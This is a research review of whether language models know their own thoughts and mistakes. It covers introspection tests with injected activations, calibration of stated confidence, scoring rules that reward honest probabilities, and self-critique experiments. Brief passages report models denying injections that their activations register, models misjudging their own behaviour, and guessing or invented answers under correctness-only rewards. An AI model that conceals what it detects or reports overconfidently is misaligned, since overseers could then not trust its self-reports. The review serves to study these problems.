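If a model has information that it doesn't express, asking about it might help. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a test that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025 to see whether models can report on their own activations. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, researchers record a model's activations while it reads text in capitals and subtract its activations for ordinary text. They then add this pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices an injected thought.

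*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers inject a pattern representing a concept into a model's activations, the model sometimes detects the injection and names the concept. It can do so before writing anything the pattern could have influenced, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text.

A model may also deny an injection that its activations register. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but these signs weakened in the final layers. By default, the model reported only 0.3% of injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had only made the model more willing to report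 injections, false reports would probably have risen much more. A model's silence, or even its denial, therefore doesn't prove that it has detected nothing.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce such denials. In three model families, one small group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and a later group helped select the position it named. Interfering with the first group could suppress the report even when the later group still supplied the position.

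However, noticing an injected concept, which is an artificial disturbance in a model's activations, is a different task from noticing a mistake in an answer. To notice a mistake in a proof, a model has to compare the proof with the rules of logic. These experiments show that a model can detect something without reporting it, but not how often this happens with real mistakes.

Models are also unreliable when asked about their own behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this by adding a short misleading statement to a mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved correctly. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini's in all ten. When shown the edit and asked whether it would change their answer, both models predicted that it would not. Training improved such predictions for three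 families of open models, but the study found no consistent sign that the improvement came from access to the models' internal processes. A model can also get better at predicting itself by learning how language models generally behave.

### Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurement

None of these later experiments compares D and C as Saunders and colleagues did, and no one seems to have published a repeat on current models. *Measuring Value Understanding in Language Models through Discriminator-Critique Gap* (Zhang, 2023) applies the term to models' understanding of human values instead. The probe experiments measure how well researchers can detect errors from a model's internal activations, but they don't test whether the same model would name the fault in a critique.

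MetaJudge, from the previous section, found that o3-mini chose the better response about as often as o3 but gave far fewer of the experts' reasons. This comes closer to showing that a model detects faults it does not put into words, but o3-mini may have chosen correctly from superficial signs without detecting the faults.

Repeating the test would require pairs of answers to the same question, the model's flaw score for each answer, and critiques that both a person and the model assess. Comparing the two assessments would show how much of C's performance comes from the human check. Planted faults would help separate real detection from reliance on cues such as style, but the results would also have to hold for the model's own mistakes. Outside researchers could do all of this with open models, but for closed models that hide token probabilities, they would have to base D on the model's stated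 confidence.

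## Does explaining an answer make the model's confidence more reliable?

Writing an explanation could raise or lower a model's confidence in its answer. Confidence could fall if the explanation exposes a gap in the argument. But every sentence written to support the answer may also make it look better justified than it is.

The first large experiments measured confidence without any explanation. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models with up to 52 billion parameters answer questions on subjects such as trivia, arithmetic and programming. They then asked each model whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence. Larger models were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Putting worked examples of such judgments in the prompt improved calibration but did little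 for AUROC, so the examples seem to have taught the models how high to set their confidence without helping them much to identify wrong answers.

Showing a model several of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. If a model proposes Sydney as the capital of Australia but most of its other answers were Canberra, that disagreement is evidence against Sydney, even without a written explanation.

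Seeing its other answers while judging one helps a newer model less reliably. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared nine confidence scores, all based on token probabilities, on five models. For most of the scores, a model first wrote four answers to each question. Seeing the other answers raised AUROC for the small Ministral-3-3B on two of three datasets and left the third unchanged, but it lowered AUROC for GPT-4.1 on two of the three. Adding "None of the above" to the list and treating its probability as a sign of doubt worked better, raising AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons.

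Kapikiran and colleagues' main finding is that small models rank their own answers about as well as large ones. On medical exam questions, GPT-4.1 was right more than twice as often as Ministral-3-3B, but its best AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.74 for the small model. GPT-4.1's mistakes may be harder to spot because it gets the easier questions right. Kapikiran and colleagues describe this as stable calibration, but they measured only AUROC, which reflects ranking, so the small models could still be badly overconfident.

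In *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* (2025), eleven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose between two of their own solutions and stated their confidence. The models that scored higher on telling correct solutions from incorrect ones were less well calibrated. The paper's scoring may partly explain this, because it gives credit for confident choices and so may favor overconfident models.

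### Explanations as a warning sign

An explanation can also help someone else decide how far to trust an answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested four early models, including GPT-3 and InstructGPT, on questions about a short text. In one text, Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question was who hangs out with a student. The prompt contained worked examples with explanations, so the models wrote explanations too, either before or after the answer.

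Ye and Durrett checked whether each explanation was consistent with the answer and whether it was factual, meaning that the text supported it. When InstructGPT explained its answers afterwards, 95% of the explanations were consistent but only 52% were factual. Factuality matched correctness in 90% of cases, with factual explanations for right answers and nonfactual ones for wrong answers, while consistency matched correctness in only 57%. *PRIMEAPE* later found, similarly, that judges' rationales fit their wrong verdicts as well as their right ones.

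Ye and Durrett used this to correct the model. They went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers and kept the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Real texts don't allow such an exact check, so they measured how many of the explanation's words also appeared in the text. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. A simple formula, fitted to 128 labeled examples, combined this word overlap with the model's probabilities and reached an accuracy of 68.5%. Accuracy was 65.4% when the probabilities were adjusted without using word overlap, and 59.4% with no adjustment. The explanation therefore carried some information that the probabilities did not. However, the method can't be used when a model answers from memory, because there is no text to check the explanation against.

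### Asking a model to critique its confidence

Zong and colleagues studied critiques of the model's confidence itself. They distinguish confidence, which is about a particular answer, from uncertainty, which is about the question. For example, a model may be very uncertain about a multiple-choice question on an obscure river but confident in its answer because the other three options are obviously wrong.

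In tests by Zong and colleagues, five models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they stated their confidence, and on open-ended questions when they stated their uncertainty. The researchers suggest that a short list of options lets a model eliminate wrong answers, while uncertainty better reflects the many possible answers to an open question. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2022, when they trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predictions rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source, but they were poorly calibrated on types of questions not covered in training.

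Zong and colleagues then had four models critique and revise their confidence five times, with all earlier rounds visible. On average, calibration improved slightly in mathematics and got worse on factual questions. Llama became less confident with each round, whatever the subject, and Qwen became more confident. If the critiques had uncovered errors, confidence should have fallen mainly on wrong answers. These steady drifts look more like each model's existing tendencies growing stronger.

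The paper's other method, CritiCal, trains the model on critiques written by a teacher model, GPT-4o. The model answers 2,000 questions and states its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o receives the answer, the confidence and a reference solution, and writes a critique of whether the confidence is too high or too low. In one example, the model wrongly answered that a dog would not respond to a bell before a grey seal. GPT-4o recommended a confidence of about 20%, because the conclusion was wrong and the model had expressed doubt before reaching it. The model then learns to write such critiques.

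For comparison, Zong and colleagues also trained models directly on confidence numbers. One version used 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, and a softer version used 80% and 20%. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence for Qwen-2.5-7B and a reasoning model of the same size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ("R1"). ComparisonQA has one-step factual questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, and MATH-Perturb has altered math problems.

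| Method | Qwen, ComparisonQA | Qwen, StrategyQA | Qwen, MATH-Perturb | R1, ComparisonQA | R1, StrategyQA | R1, MATH-Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asking | 0.195 | 0.226 | 0.609 | 0.326 | 0.261 | 0.480 |
| Self-critique | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.610 | 0.327 | 0.278 | 0.516 |
| Training on 0% and 100% | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.617 | 0.332 | 0.242 | 0.487 |
| Training on 20% and 80% | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.611 | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.467 |
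| Training on critiques | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.588 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.432 |

Self-critique made the ECE worse in all six columns, though by only 0.001 in two of them. Training on critiques did not help on ComparisonQA, where training on plain numbers gave the same result. It did best on the other two datasets. Zong and colleagues attribute this to the longer reasoning in those answers, which gives a critique more to assess.

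The improvement in ECE on StrategyQA may come largely from higher accuracy rather than from changes in confidence. For an overconfident model, ECE is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls when the model gets more answers right, even if its confidence stays the same. After training on critiques, the reasoning model's ECE fell by 0.085 and its accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points, while Qwen's ECE fell by 0.047 and its accuracy rose by 3.9 points. AUROC also rose, from 0.559 to 0.630 for the reasoning model and from 0.612 to 0.644 for Qwen, so both models got somewhat better at ranking their answers. The accuracies fit a test set of only 229 questions, in which case Qwen's gain would be nine more correct answers.

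In mathematics, the reasoning model still had an AUROC of only 0.328 after training, so it usually gave a right answer less confidence than a wrong one. But its ECE was lower than that of its teacher, GPT-4o, which had an ECE of 0.526 on the same problems. The model could become better calibrated than its teacher because GPT-4o had the reference solutions when it wrote the critiques and did not need to know how reliable its own answers were.

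### Confidence after repeated revision

Repeatedly revising answers can also make models overconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B and a reasoning model derived from Llama answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then write feedback on their answers and revise them over several rounds. They measured confidence using token probabilities. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were correct less often than at the start. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise with the number of rounds, but it was lower when the models wrote a chain of thought, particularly for Llama-2.

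Llama-2's accuracy also fell over the rounds, which alone would raise the ECE of a model whose confidence stayed high. Huang and colleagues tried to correct the confidence by rescaling the probabilities with a small trained network. Rescaling once, after all the revisions, gave the lowest ECE in their main results, although they recommend rescaling after every round in the paper's abstract. When they rescaled only at the start, the later revisions undid the benefit.

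In Zong and colleagues' study, Llama became less confident over repeated rounds, so repetition does not always raise confidence. However, they asked for a critique of the confidence, while Huang and colleagues asked for feedback on the answer. A model that has just "corrected" its answer may become more confident because of the correction.

### Do reasoning models know when they are right?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length. Each model answered a question, reasoned about its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

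Reasoning models' confidence was more reliable even when they got about as many answers right as their counterparts. On trivia questions, GLM-Z1 was about as accurate as GLM-4 (82.4% and 81.4%), but its ECE was 0.029 instead of 0.084 and its AUROC was 0.777 instead of 0.675. Yoon and colleagues also cut the chains of thought short at various points. Reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of the chain was kept, while non-reasoning models showed no such trend and some got worse.

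To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers took chains of thought from R1-Distill-Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter model, and removed one element at a time, mostly using GPT-4.1. They then asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| What the model had before it | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
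| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain of thought | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Calibration improved mainly because the model considered other answers and changed course, while explicit reasoning about confidence contributed little. A chain of thought that led straight to an answer left the ECE about as high as no chain of thought. This suggests that ordinary explanations may not improve calibration much, since they usually argue for only one answer. It also fits the 2022 finding that a model evaluates an answer more accurately after seeing its other attempts.

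This kind of reasoning also helped models without special training. With three examples of it in the prompt, GLM-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Lengthening a reasoning model's chain of thought by adding "Wait" to the end did not reliably help, so extra length alone does not explain the gains.

Other experiments found more mixed effects on factual questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated on tasks that need reasoning, but that small models trained to imitate another model's chains of thought were often worse calibrated than ordinary models on factual tasks. Open reasoning models also said "I don't know" much less often. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), critically reviewing their own reasoning made most reasoning models less overconfident, especially on hard questions, but made Claude's calibration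 considerably worse. A mild request for reflection did not have the same benefit as a critical one.

The effect also depends on how confidence is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made token probabilities less well calibrated. For one model on visual mathematics problems, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured by the agreement among several sampled answers, reasoning improved calibration in all sixteen comparisons. A chain of thought probably concentrates the token probabilities on one answer, much as a single rationale narrows a judge's scores, but a new sample can still reach a different answer.

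*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a theory of why long reasoning could cause overconfidence. In this theory, the model commits to an answer early, builds each later step on it, and becomes more confident because the steps are consistent with the answer. Yoon and colleagues' one-sided chains of thought behaved much like this, but the theory leaves out the backtracking that made their full chains useful.

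Hiremath and Hiremath's data do not support their claim. On 47 trick questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every level of reasoning. The ECE values and this gap can't both be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

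The wording of a chain of thought can also affect confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identified phrases that tend to make a model overconfident, and found that preventing the model from writing them improved calibration. In Yoon and colleagues' table, removing expressions of doubt raised the ECE, meaning calibration got worse, but improved the AUROC. The model then gave mainly two levels of confidence, 95% and 65%. Both were too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones well.

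Newer models don't benefit uniformly either. *TRAPSBench* (2026) asked models questions about videos, including questions that could not be answered from the video. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 4 to 13 percentage points better at recognizing when to decline. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro reason less barely changed its calibration, but when it answered an unanswerable question, it invented something in the video 96% of the time, up from 87%.

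### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers. A wrong guess then costs no more than admitting ignorance, so the model has every reason to guess and none to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model states a confidence q along with its answer, and receives

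reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer.

To see why this favors honesty, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is a penalty for any difference between the stated confidence and the true probability, so the average reward is highest when q = p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 with a stated confidence of 60% and only 0.20 with 100%. The square is needed because if the penalty were the plain distance between q and c, it would average 0.48 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.40 for 100%, and training would push the model to exaggerate.

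An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence also fail when combined with a reward for right answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

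Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. The model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To test the effect of this analysis separately, they left it out for the model trained with the new reward and added it for one trained only on correctness.

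| Reward in training | Analysis of uncertainty | ECE, same type of question | ECE, six other datasets | Tokens, same type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| Correctness and confidence | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| Correctness and confidence | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The analysis helped in both cases, but the reward helped far more. Accuracy on the trained type of question stayed between 61.7% and 63.0% in all four, so more correct answers can't explain the better calibration, though they may in CritiCal. On the other datasets, training on correctness alone made calibration worse than it was before training, when the ECE was 0.40.

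The model with the new reward had written analyses throughout its training, so the third row does not show how well a model would do if it had never learned to write them. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to read the correctness-only model's answers and reasoning and output a confidence without writing anything. Its ECE was 0.07 on the trained type of question and 0.24 on the others, close to the results with both the new reward and the analysis. Good calibration therefore seems possible without a written analysis, though this approach requires running a second model.

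Sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging the resulting confidence scores brought only a small further gain, because the analyses mostly agreed. The model also remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave different answers to the same question across samples, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

In *CALIBER*, a model learns to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Training compares the first estimate with the results of a group of answers, and the second with the result of the specific answer given.

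### How often current models guess

A model that knows the limits of its knowledge should decline some questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate". In September 2026, the firm reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Accuracy rose only modestly, so the drop came mainly from the model declining more often. A model with a 51% rate that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly still gives about 20 wrong answers.

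A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that it is good at recognizing what it knows. The lowest rate on one of Artificial Analysis's results pages, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that does not reason before answering. The benchmark's overall score therefore counts both knowledge and wrong guesses. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on that page, 44, at high reasoning effort. It scored 43 at the next setting up, so longer reasoning did not improve its balance between answering and declining.

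## Does critiquing its own answer lead a model to a better one?

A model that revises its answers can fix wrong ones, but it can also spoil right ones. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right. The model checks its answers and flags some as wrong: a share d of the wrong ones and a share m of the right ones. It then fixes a share f of the wrong answers it flagged and spoils a share b of the right answers it flagged. Its accuracy changes by

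(1 − a)·d·f − a·m·b.

Suppose a model flags half of its wrong answers and corrects 60% of those. It also flags 10% of its right answers and changes 70% of those to wrong ones. If it starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000, it corrects 60 and spoils 56, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. If it starts with 950 right answers, it corrects 15 and spoils about 67, a loss of about 5.2 points. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

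Gains and losses balance when

a = d·f / (d·f + m·b),

which in this example is 0.30 / 0.37, or 81%. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if d·f is more than 19 times m·b. Strong models may find this especially hard, because their remaining errors tend to be on difficult questions, where they are less likely to notice a mistake or know how to fix it.

If a model never flags a right answer as wrong, m is 0 and revision can't lower its accuracy. Some of the first reports of successful self-critique came from experiments that used outside help to keep m at 0.

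### The early gains and the case against them

*Self-Refine*, discussed earlier for its comparison of specific and generic feedback, was also the best-known early evidence for self-critique. Madaan and colleagues had three models attempt seven tasks, then criticize and revise their answers for up to four rounds. The table shows the scores before and after revision. Depending on the task, the score measures how often the model succeeded or how often raters preferred its output.

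| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Making code readable | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
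| Writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Mathematics was the exception. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed, because its feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an external source identified the wrong answers.

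Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined gains that others had reported on reasoning questions. Two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of critique and revision with this stopping rule, then let the models decide whether to keep an answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

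| Model and questions | First answer | Stops when the answer is right | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the stopping rule, every loss became a gain. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, random guessing under the same rule would also have looked like self-correction. A guesser who never repeats an option and stops when right would fix, on average, 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 of the wrong answers in two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with critiques. It would raise GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, more than it reached with critiques.

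Without the rule, GPT-3.5 changed more mathematics answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Its sharp drop in accuracy on common-sense questions probably came from the request to look for problems. The wrong options in that dataset often seem somewhat relevant, so the request may push a model to switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4-Turbo, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 9.5 points with all of them.

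Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look effective. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task that involves writing a sentence with many given concepts, but their feedback prompt described the task more fully than their first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-critique then lowered the score to 75.1%.

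Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended these objections to the wider field in a survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They separated three claims that earlier papers had often mixed up: that a model can improve its best first answer without outside help, that it can do so with external information, and that the result is better than that of other methods. They found no reliable evidence for the first claim in general tasks with prompting alone. Besides stopping rules and weak first prompts, they objected to experiments on harmful text in which the first prompt never asked the model to avoid harm.

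Critiquing its own answer may help a model when checking the answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model asked to name several politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, which is easier than producing the whole list. A model can also easily check whether a sentence contains five required words.

### Finding errors and fixing them

A failed revision can mean that the model didn't find the error or that it couldn't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. The models generally struggled to find logical mistakes, even in unambiguous cases. When the researchers showed the models where the mistake was, performance rose on all five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate the mistake in a student's solution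 even when given the reference solution.

Madaan and colleagues reviewed 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics and also attributed most of the failures to the critique. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6% did the model carry out good feedback badly. The 61% suggests that a model that can locate a mistake can't always find the right fix.

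Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how well GPT-4 checks answers to puzzles that a program can also verify. Game of 24 requires making 24 from four numbers. Graph coloring requires coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of actions and facts disguised. GPT-4 answered 100 problems of each type and revised each answer for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if the checker, either GPT-4 or a program, accepted it. All figures are percentages.

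| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Up to 15 fresh answers, program checks | Right answers GPT-4 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 20.7 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 97.1 |

The last column is m in the formula and comes from a separate test of checking alone. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colorings, often citing connections that didn't exist, so the loop rarely kept a right answer. In Game of 24, some rejections contradicted GPT-4's own arithmetic. Of the expressions that equaled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%.

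Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters little and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable checker. Three of the four tasks support this. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% from fresh answers. Blocksworld was also the only task on which GPT-4's own checking helped.

### People and models revising under the same conditions

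The most detailed recent evidence against self-critique compares models with people. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had both answer questions and then look at the answers again, with the option of changing them. The people were non-expert crowdworkers, with about five for each question. The three tasks were:

- guessing the rating from 1 to 10 that went with a film review (908 reviews)
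- deciding which of four rationales best matched a given answer to a mathematics question (709 questions)
- answering questions about the order and timing of events in a text (250 questions)

The mathematics task doesn't require solving the problem, and the given answer may be wrong. In the table, the film column shows average squared error, so lower is better. The other two columns show accuracy in percent.

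| | Film ratings | Mathematics | Timing of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
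| People, combined by vote | 1.750 → 1.510 | 90.3 → 97.6 | 44.8 → 58.0 |

People improved on all three tasks. Every model got worse at film ratings, and the models changed little on the other two. People started lower on two of the tasks, so they had more room to improve. After revising, the average person was about as good as the models at film ratings but still worse than all of them on the timing questions.

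The large gains in the human vote should be interpreted with some caution. When Tao and colleagues measured agreement among people, their second-pass data combined people's revisions of their own answers with their revisions of other people's answers, which roughly doubled the number of answers per question. If the votes in the table also use this combined data, part of the gain comes from having more votes and from seeing someone else's answer.

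To separate the effect of revision from chance, Tao and colleagues ran each model ten times and compared revised answers with new answers written without seeing the first answer. Revision made all five models significantly worse at film ratings. In mathematics, it made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's accuracy by 2 points. On the timing questions, Claude was significantly more accurate with revision (54.8%) than without it (53.0%), although Tao and colleagues write that revision never produced a significant gain.

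The models detected some of their errors in mathematics, changing wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. That is often not enough to raise accuracy, because in a multiple-choice question, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong one may just produce another wrong answer. Suppose a third of the changed wrong answers become right, as random guessing would achieve. By the formula, a model with 80% accuracy then breaks even only if it changes wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones. DeepSeek-R1, at 94.8%, would need a ratio of about 55.

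In another test, the researchers told each model whether its first mathematics answer was right, without giving the correct option. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers, but Mistral Large and Llama fixed only 17% of their wrong ones, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Guessing among the other three options would fix 33%. The weaker models therefore failed at fixing errors as well as at finding them, which limits Tyen and colleagues' conclusion that models can correct mistakes. They had told their models where the mistake was, which helps far more than saying only that the answer is wrong.

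Tao and colleagues also had models and people revise each other's answers. People's revisions helped at least as much as they hurt for nearly every source of answers, even when the source was better at the task than the people revising. Models usually made other models' film ratings worse but improved people's ratings, apparently because people's initial ratings were less accurate and the models changed them to be closer to what the models would have given.

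Two newer models did no better in the paper's appendix. Over five runs of the mathematics task, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2 from 84.21% to 83.14%. GPT-5-mini's drop is small enough to be chance. It also had only about 23 wrong answers to fix, so changing a few right answers to wrong ones would cancel any benefit. The appendix doesn't cover film ratings.

The experiment's design limits what we can conclude about critiques. The second prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. When Tao and colleagues instead told models to revise film ratings only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and the loss shrank, though it didn't disappear. The required output format also put the new answer before a comment of one or two sentences. Models without a separate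 chain of thought therefore had to choose their second answer before writing anything about the first, so for them the experiment tests reconsidering an answer more than critiquing it.

### Checking a plan one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the critique much more structure. Their models wrote plans for Blocksworld and other planning problems in a formal language that states, for each action, what must be true before it and what changes after it. The same model then checked its plan. For every action, the prompt told it to:

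1. look up the action's preconditions
2. check whether they held
3. apply the action and write down the resulting state.

If the model found a fault, it wrote a new plan with the old plan and the critique in its context, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used an external program only to score the final plan.

In one example, a plan put block 3 on block 2 and three steps later tried to pick up block 2. The critic had listed where every block was after each action. The list showed that block 2 had another block on top of it, so the critic rejected the plan.

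The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. In the last column, a program replaced the model as the checker.

| Problems | First plan | After self-critique | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
| Package delivery | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
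| Package delivery, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Moving through rooms with keys | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Moving through rooms with keys, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

Taking the majority verdict of five critiques raised the result for 3 to 5 blocks to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on these problems, from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o improved from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

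These results contradict the view that self-critique needs external feedback to work. The critic's most common error was accepting a bad plan, and it very rarely rejected a good one. In the formula, m was close to 0, so revision was unlikely to spoil a good plan.

The instructions for checking produced most of the gain. On a separate set of 1,000 problems with 3 to 7 blocks, the full prompt raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. Removing the definitions of the actions lowered the final success rate to 74.4%, and removing the three numbered steps as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt asked only for a chain of thought and no longer told the model to verify each action, success rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

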